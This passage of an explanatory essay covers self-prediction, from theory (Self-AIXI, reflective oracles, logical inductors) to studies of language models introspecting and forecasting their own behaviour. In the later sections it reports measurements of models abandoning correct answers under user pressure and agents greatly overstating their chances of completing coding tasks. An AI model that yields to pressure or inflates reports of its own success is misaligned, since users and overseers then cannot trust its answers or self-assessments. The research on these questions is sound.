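where the sum runs over all policies π and environments ν, ω and w are their current weights, and Q is the expected reward from taking a in environment ν and then following π.

Suppose a delivery robot knows its environment but is unsure whether its own policy is careful or reckless, and gives the two equal weights. The careful policy assigned the robot's last action a probability of 0.9, and the reckless one assigned it 0.3, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A shortcut across ice is worth 0.8 if the robot drives carefully afterwards and 0.2 if it drives recklessly. The robot therefore values the shortcut at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The main road is worth 0.6 either way, so the robot takes the shortcut.

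The predicted behaviour doesn't have to be optimal at the start. By choosing the best next action each time, the agent may do better than it predicted. The agent then adjusts its predictions to the improved behaviour, which gives it a better basis for the next choice.

For this to work, the policies that the agent considers should include the one it actually follows. Game theorists call a similar requirement the grain of truth, after a 1993 paper by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who try to learn one another's strategies. The requirement is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the whole collection of policies it considers. For example, if the collection contains every computable policy, an agent that averages over all of them is not computable, so its own policy is not in the collection. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle. Their collection contains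 the policies that a program can carry out by consulting the oracle, and the agent's own policy is one of these. The agent can therefore predict itself with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

Consistent beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. The 2023 paper concluded that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, and Hayashi and Takahashi build on that conclusion. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that Wyeth found unjustified assumptions in the proof in 2025. One difficulty for any such proof is that an agent learns how it behaves only in situations it encounters. If the robot never takes the short cut, it may go on believing that it would drive recklessly on the ice, and so stay on the main road.

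Kim and Lee repair the proof by making the agent take a random action with a small probability τ at each step. If τ is 10% and there are two actions, each action has at least a 5% chance at every step. Any particular sequence of three actions then has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance, so the agent's predictions must eventually be accurate for all such sequences. Later rewards count for less, so sequences beyond a certain length hardly matter. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's expected reward eventually comes within a small distance of the best possible and stays there. The distance depends on τ, because an agent that keeps acting at random can't be perfect.

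They also introduce an agent called AIQI, which relies even more heavily on self-prediction. It has no model of its environment, and predicts only how much reward it will receive after each possible action, given how it will behave afterwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 10% less than the one before, their theorem can guarantee that AIQI comes within 0.1 of the best possible value. This requires, among other settings, that AIQI act at random in at most one step in a thousand. But AIQI may do badly if it has to learn from a record of another agent's behaviour, because it may then predict that agent's rewards instead of its own.

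Both guarantees still assume a grain of truth. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition, so the agents their theorems describe are idealisations like AIXI.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Reflective oracles also help with prediction when there are no actions to choose. Solomonoff induction forecasts the next bit of a sequence by combining a huge class of hypotheses. Hypotheses with short descriptions start with more weight, and those that fit the data gain weight. The combined forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses, so the class generally doesn't contain hypotheses about sequences that depend on those forecasts.

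This can prevent the predictor from learning a very simple rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and an adversary who can see the forecasts chooses the odd-numbered bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the adversary can make the ordinary Solomonoff predictor give the correct even-numbered bit a probability well below 1 infinitely often.

Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a predictor with a reflective oracle does learn the rule. This predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, and so does anything that a program can compute from its forecasts. The class therefore contains a hypothesis H that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and applies the rule to the even-numbered ones. The predictor gives H some weight, which limits how much better H can do than the predictor. The adversary's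 choices don't affect this comparison, because H and the predictor make the same forecasts about them. If H takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the predictor can give the correct even-numbered bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, and the probability it gives to the correct even-numbered bit approaches 1.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if it makes infinitely many forecasts close to 70%, about 70% of those bits are 1. Suppose an adversary always chooses whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Whenever the predictor gives a 1 less than a 45% chance, the bit is a 1. Infinitely many such forecasts would violate calibration, so there can be only finitely many. The same holds for forecasts above 55%, and for any other margin around 50%, so the forecasts approach 50%. The forecasts then match how often 1s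 occur, but guessing the more likely bit would be wrong every time.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

The reasoners above assign probabilities to the outputs of programs or to future events. A reasoner could also assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities. P(A) denotes the probability that a reasoner assigns to statement A. Ideally, the reasoner would know all its own probabilities exactly, so that if P(A) is 0.3, it is certain that P(A) is 0.3.

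A reasoner cannot always be certain of the facts about its own probabilities if it can consider a sentence S equivalent to "P(S) is less than 0.5", where P(S) is the probability it assigns to S. If P(S) were less than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of this, and hence certain of S, so P(S) would be 1. If P(S) were 0.5 or more, the reasoner would be certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0.

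In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues proposed a slightly weaker condition, the probabilistic reflection principle. For any statement A and any fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The reasoner is certain that its probability for a statement lies in every open interval that contains it, however narrow, but it need not be certain of the exact value. P(S) can then be 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(S) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between 0.499999 and 0.500001, but assigns only a 50% probability to P(S) being less than 0.5. Christiano and colleagues used a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all statements at once.

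Like reflective oracles, these probabilities are an ideal that no program can compute. They give probability 1 to every provable statement, however long its proof, but a real reasoner has to decide how likely a statement is before finding a proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The program publishes a new list of prices every day, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have proved every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n symbols.

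Imaginary traders buy and sell shares at these prices. The amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is *efficient* if it can work out its strategy for day n in time that grows at most polynomially with n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some way of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements that is compatible with the theorems revealed so far.

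A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a logical inductor is a procedure whose prices meet this criterion. Suppose a market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share every day. Once the deductive process had revealed a proof, the trader would gain 50 cents on every further share, so this market would fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody can prove. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are worth at least $10 together. A logical inductor must therefore keep its probabilities consistent with one another even for statements that will never be proved or disproved.

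Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor as follows:

1. List all efficient traders, and limit how much each may lose.
2. On day n, combine the first n traders into one large trader, with less weight for those later in the list.
3. Search for prices at which the large trader's orders for that day can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The search in step 3 always succeeds. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the large trader would gain nothing at some prices, and prices close enough to these also satisfy the search. Over all days, the large trader gains less than $1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none can. An ordinary program can carry out the search because the prices need only be approximately right, whereas a reflective oracle has to answer correctly even when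 a probability is extremely close to the threshold.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is less than 80 cents".

If the price of χₙ on day n is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 90 cents. A trader who could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell otherwise would always win. But orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader who buys at 70 cents and sells at 90 must make no trade at some price in between.

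Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that efficient traders can't tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. To them, the price appears to be slightly below 80 cents on 80% of days, which makes the sentence true, and at or above 80 cents on the other 20%. Someone who buys at about 80 cents therefore gains 20 cents four times out of five and loses 80 cents the rest of the time, so they break even on average.

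The result agrees with the reflective oracle case, where a program that reverses its answer at a threshold of 0.8 outputs 1 in 80% of runs. But a logical inductor is deterministic. Its price on day n is a definite number that determines whether χₙ is true, so anyone who computes the price precisely enough can find out afterwards. On day n, the inductor is still uncertain whether χₙ is true.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

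Except in cases like the sentences χₙ, a logical inductor learns what probabilities it assigns. Suppose an efficient program generates one statement each day, and consider the claim that the inductor gives today's statement a probability between 60% and 70% today. The inductor gives this claim a probability close to 1 if the statement's probability is inside the range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin and the errors shrink towards zero over time. This is a computable counterpart of the reflection principle, and like that principle, it guarantees nothing at the exact boundary, where the probabilities of the sentences χₙ end up.

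Logical inductors can also predict the results of computations long before anyone could finish them. If an efficient program generates a list of programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the n-th program halting approaches 1. This holds even if nobody will see the programs halt until much later. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 95 cents, wait for the program to halt, collect $1, and start again. The trader would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk.

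The halting theorem still holds, because the inductor does not reach certainty about every program:

- If the programs on the list provably never halt, the probability that the n-th one halts approaches 0.
- If a program never halts but the formal system can't prove it, the inductor's probability that it halts settles at some value above 0.
- Even then, the inductor learns not to wait for it. For any computable time limit, however fast it grows with n, the probability that such a program halts within the limit approaches 0.

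The same methods apply to statements about what a reasoner will output. If its answers to a list of questions follow a pattern that an efficient trader could use, the inductor learns the pattern, even if the reasoner needs far longer than n days' worth of deduction to produce each answer. If there is no such pattern, the inductor learns the right frequencies. For example, it gives about a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, if no efficient method can predict the digits better.

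A logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to the consistency of its underlying formal system, within limits. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns to the system having no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to the system having no such proof of any length stays below 1, in keeping with Gödel's second theorem.

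Finally, a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs. Its probability for a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. If it assumes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it gives that statement a probability of at least about 95% today, even if it would otherwise consider the statement unlikely. The Löbian obstacle prevents a proof system from trusting its own later proofs in the corresponding way.

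This trust has a sensible exception. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "the inductor's probability for A a year from now will be less than 50%". If that later probability is exactly 50%, then A is false, and the inductor can work this out today. So, given that its later probability will be exactly 50%, it gives A a probability close to 0 and disagrees with its later self. But given only that the later probability will be *close* to 50%, it gives A a probability of about 50%. For this reason, the theorem about trust uses thresholds that take effect gradually over a narrow range.

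Trusting one's later beliefs differs from being able to approve a successor. The theorem concerns probabilities that the same procedure will assign later, whereas the power station's controller had to decide whether to hand over to new code. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about which questions to work on.

### How long it takes

All these results concern the long run. If someone replaced an inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense, the new sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader could profit from the nonsense for only a limited time. The theorems about the inductor's own beliefs also concern infinite lists of statements, so they don't guarantee an accurate probability for a single statement about the inductor on a particular day.

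There is also no general way to calculate how long a provable statement's price will take to get close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every threshold below $1, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above the threshold if the statement were provable. Someone could then find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a threshold that the price fails to exceed on some day after the deadline. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If it isn't provable, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which statements are provable in a system like Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

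The construction is also extremely slow. To test a single list of prices, it has to consider every combination of truth values for the statements the large trader bets on. For 30 statements there are more than a billion combinations, and the search may have to test a great many lists before finding one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A faster inductor might exist, but it would still have no computable deadline for reaching accurate beliefs. So even if a real system were a logical inductor, someone would have to measure how well it predicts itself after a given amount of computation, because the theorems don't show this.

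## How well do language models predict themselves?

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on self-prediction because researchers can ask a model what it would do in some situation, then put a fresh copy in that situation and compare its behavior with the prediction.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network makes one pass through its layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

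### Models trained on their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of answers they had not given. One question was what the second character of the model's response would be if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model writes "Fuji" when it gets only the original prompt, the correct prediction is "u". The researchers also asked whether the model would reply with an odd or an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

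At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on other sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could get better at predicting itself just by learning patterns in the examples, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the first from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

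In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves within a single pass, with earlier layers working out "Fuji" and later ones extracting the "u". This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. They also did not always predict themselves better than other models could. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give way to pressure such as "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this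 about Llama.

### Privileged access or similarity?

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't get. But a model asked to predict any system's answer may work out its own answer and report that. This guess will be more accurate the more the system resembles the model, so it will be most accurate when the model is predicting itself.

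Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for privileged access in 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways, by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences and by asking it which was better. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but they did not. Similarity between models explained how well one model's replies matched another's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

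This shows that beating a dissimilar model is weak evidence of privileged access. It doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Binder's models showed a clear advantage only after training, and Song's models had no such training.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter requirement, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than one another's. The test was hard, though, because the software applies the temperature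 after the network has computed its probabilities.

Results from 2026 still conflict on whether a model has privileged access that lets it predict itself better than other models can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. The outside models came from different model families, so similarity could account for some of the advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still treats privileged access as a hypothesis.

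The dispute matters less for self-prediction than for introspection. A model that gets "u" by running its usual computation on the hypothetical prompt may not be inspecting itself in any interesting sense, but it has computed its output before producing it.

### Predicting tendencies

People who deploy a model usually care more about its habits, such as whether it lies under pressure, than about the second character of its output. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared predictions of such habits with measurements from nine behavioural tests. They tested six small and medium-sized models once each, and three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without written reasoning, which gave twelve entries.

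In one test, a model answered exam questions, and a simulated user then insisted that a different option was correct. The researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject. They also asked it to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

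The averages over all models and tests were low:

| What the predictor had | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made significantly better use of a model's record than that model did. Averaging the other models' self-reports, given after they had seen the exact questions, produced a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour. The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53.

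Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but know little about which tendencies are their own. However, when models predicted their own behaviour from the exact questions, their predictions added a little information beyond what the other models' behaviour provided, mainly in two of the nine tests. The leading models' unaided self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, although the margin of error allows for a modest advantage.

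The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that, in the tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

### Predicting a word or a conclusion

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results from narrower questions in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models to name the k-th word of their answer to a prompt, with k between 1 and 10, again without written reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B scored 60.4%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Hermes 4 405B 38.2%. None of the models had special training for this. Across the paper's tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity in the way the grammar experiment did.

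The same researchers tested whether a model can foresee the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning. They gave it an ethical dilemma with two options, A and B, let it reason at length ten times, and averaged the probabilities it ended with. They then asked it, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose. For comparison, they also asked it to resolve the dilemma immediately. They measured how far each quick answer was from the reasoned one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

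p(A) · log[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) · log[p(B)/q(B)],

where p is the distribution after reasoning and q is the quick one. The divergence is 0 if the two agree. Suppose that a model chooses A 80% of the time after reasoning. An immediate answer split 50–50 has a divergence of about 0.19 (using natural logarithms), and a prediction of 70% for A has one of about 0.03.

GPT 5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned choice than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues say this "definitively shows" that models have access to their long-term behaviour. But their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests that GPT 5.2 may have thought better about the dilemma rather than known more about itself. When asked for a prediction, Qwen3-32B spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which the researchers conjecture led to a broader analysis. Either way, GPT 5.2 got nearer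 to its conclusion without the long reasoning, which is some evidence that it can take a shortcut, much as a program can use a formula instead of adding a million numbers.

### Reporting internal states

A model that could read its own internal states might use them to forecast its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the internal activity of Claude models, then asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the most favourable settings, the best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

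In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such a model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models, so his result might still hold. They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models, so success didn't require access to internal states.

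Information can also be present in a network without the model being able to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the network's activity. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of this training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score fell to 37.7% when they introduced the disturbance at a later layer.

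Even in a network with random weights, the disturbance left enough of a trace for the probe to locate it 37.2% of the time. Locating a disturbance is therefore fairly easy, and a model that can do it may still have little access to the rest of its computation. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same trace when it answers.

### Forecasting success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which tasks it will complete, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro that each require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task. Other copies estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or after seeing the proposed solution.

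| Model | Actual success | Forecast after seeing the solution | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. All three models' forecasts were far too optimistic and barely distinguished successes from failures. The rankings were slightly better before the models saw the solution than after, perhaps because plausible-looking solutions raised the forecasts, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

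Forecasts during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

Telling the models to look for bugs made them less optimistic. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, a simple correction that anyone with a record of past results could have made. A forecast of 35% for every task would also have had the right average, but it would not help anyone decide which tasks to delegate.

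Barkan, Black and Sourbut (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, 2025) also found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to accept.

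### Where the errors come from

Random sampling limits how accurately anyone can predict a single answer. Binder and colleagues describe a model that, asked to name an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Nobody can predict the animal correctly more than 60% of the time, or its second letter more than 70%. A model can predict the probabilities correctly, and Llama's predictions of them improved considerably after training on its own behaviour. But the study's main accuracy figures come from answers at temperature 0, so randomness doesn't explain why they stayed below 50%.

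Sampling also affects predictions of rates, because researchers estimate each rate from a limited number of trials. Even perfect predictions of the true rates would not correlate perfectly with these estimates. The highest expected correlation, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of the share of variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the rates. Suppose a model's true rates differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and estimating each rate from 20 trials adds an error of about 11 points. Real differences then account for 15²/(15² + 11²), or about 0.65, of the variance, so the noise ceiling is about 0.81.

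Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling that noise puts on each model's score on each test, and excluded cases where it was below about 0.71. The typical model reached only 27% of its ceiling even when it could see the exact questions, so noise does not explain most of the shortfall.

They also used the ceiling c to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it. If the average behaviour of other models has correlation r with the target's, the specific share is

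1 − (r/c)².

This was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and up to about 0.97 for tests of whether an agent obeys a company's policy. Exam accuracy therefore gives a model little chance to show self-knowledge. The policy tests give it far more, but in those tests the models saw only the start of a long conversation and had to predict the rest.

Models also mispredict themselves because they have too little computation. A model that must predict immediately has only a few passes through its layers, so it can't retrace an answer that may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular model, but a shortcut may not exist for decisions that take shape during the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its action tended to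 rise as its reasoning went on. Experimenters impose this limit by forbidding written reasoning before the prediction. Without that rule, a model could write a trial answer and report the result, which is accurate but no quicker than answering.

Ordinary training does little to teach models about themselves. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that models never observe their internal states during training. For example, some networks contain many components called experts and send each token to only a few of them, but the training text doesn't show which experts handled a token. When Geiping trained models to report such facts, they learned to do so without losing other abilities.

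Training has been less successful at improving models' predictions of their own habits. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training with Llama 3.3 70B, the model's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a single answer is already present in the network's activity when the model makes the prediction, so training only has to connect it to the output, while a rate over many situations isn't present in any one pass.

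Models trained instead on their own measured rates learned to predict those rates but not others. The training also changed their behaviour, so the rates they had learned from were partly out of date. This resembles the pollster's problem of finding a forecast that stays correct after publication. Gemma's behaviour barely changed during training in this experiment, and a model like that comes close to such a fixed point in one round.

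### Could the models have contradicted their predictions?

None of the experiments above lets a model read a prediction of its own behaviour and then do the opposite, as the diagonal argument requires. Binder and colleagues checked each prediction in a separate conversation, where the model had no access to it. Naphade and colleagues sampled the reasoned choices before asking for predictions of them. Kaddour and colleagues used separate copies of a model for the work and the forecasting. Blandfort and Pawar explicitly assume that asking a model about its behaviour doesn't influence that behaviour.

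Other recent designs are similar. *Blind Spots* (2026) asks for a probability of success before each task and averages five such estimates. The agent in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) doesn't use the forecast to decide what to do or when to stop.

Some experiments come closer to feeding a model's predictions back to it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes its estimated chance of success beside every action. If earlier estimates remain in the text it reads, they could affect what it does next, but nothing in the task rewards it for proving them wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers showed a model its own earlier answer to a question and let it either stand by the answer or say that it didn't know. The model could react to what it had written, but it hadn't written a prediction of its next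 choice.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning with a sentence stating that a particular move was correct. When the sentence named the model's second choice, the model switched to it in every case where its confidence in its action had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been 95% or more. When the sentence named the model's first choice, the average probability of that choice rose from about 76% to 99%. These sentences stated which move was correct, not which move the model would make. If models respond to predictions in the same way, showing a model a prediction of its move would tend to make the prediction come true.

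The errors in all these tests therefore come from sampling, limited computation and training, and better engineering could reduce them. If a model always follows instructions, an experimenter could make errors unavoidable by copying the model's yes/no prediction into the question and telling it to give the opposite answer.
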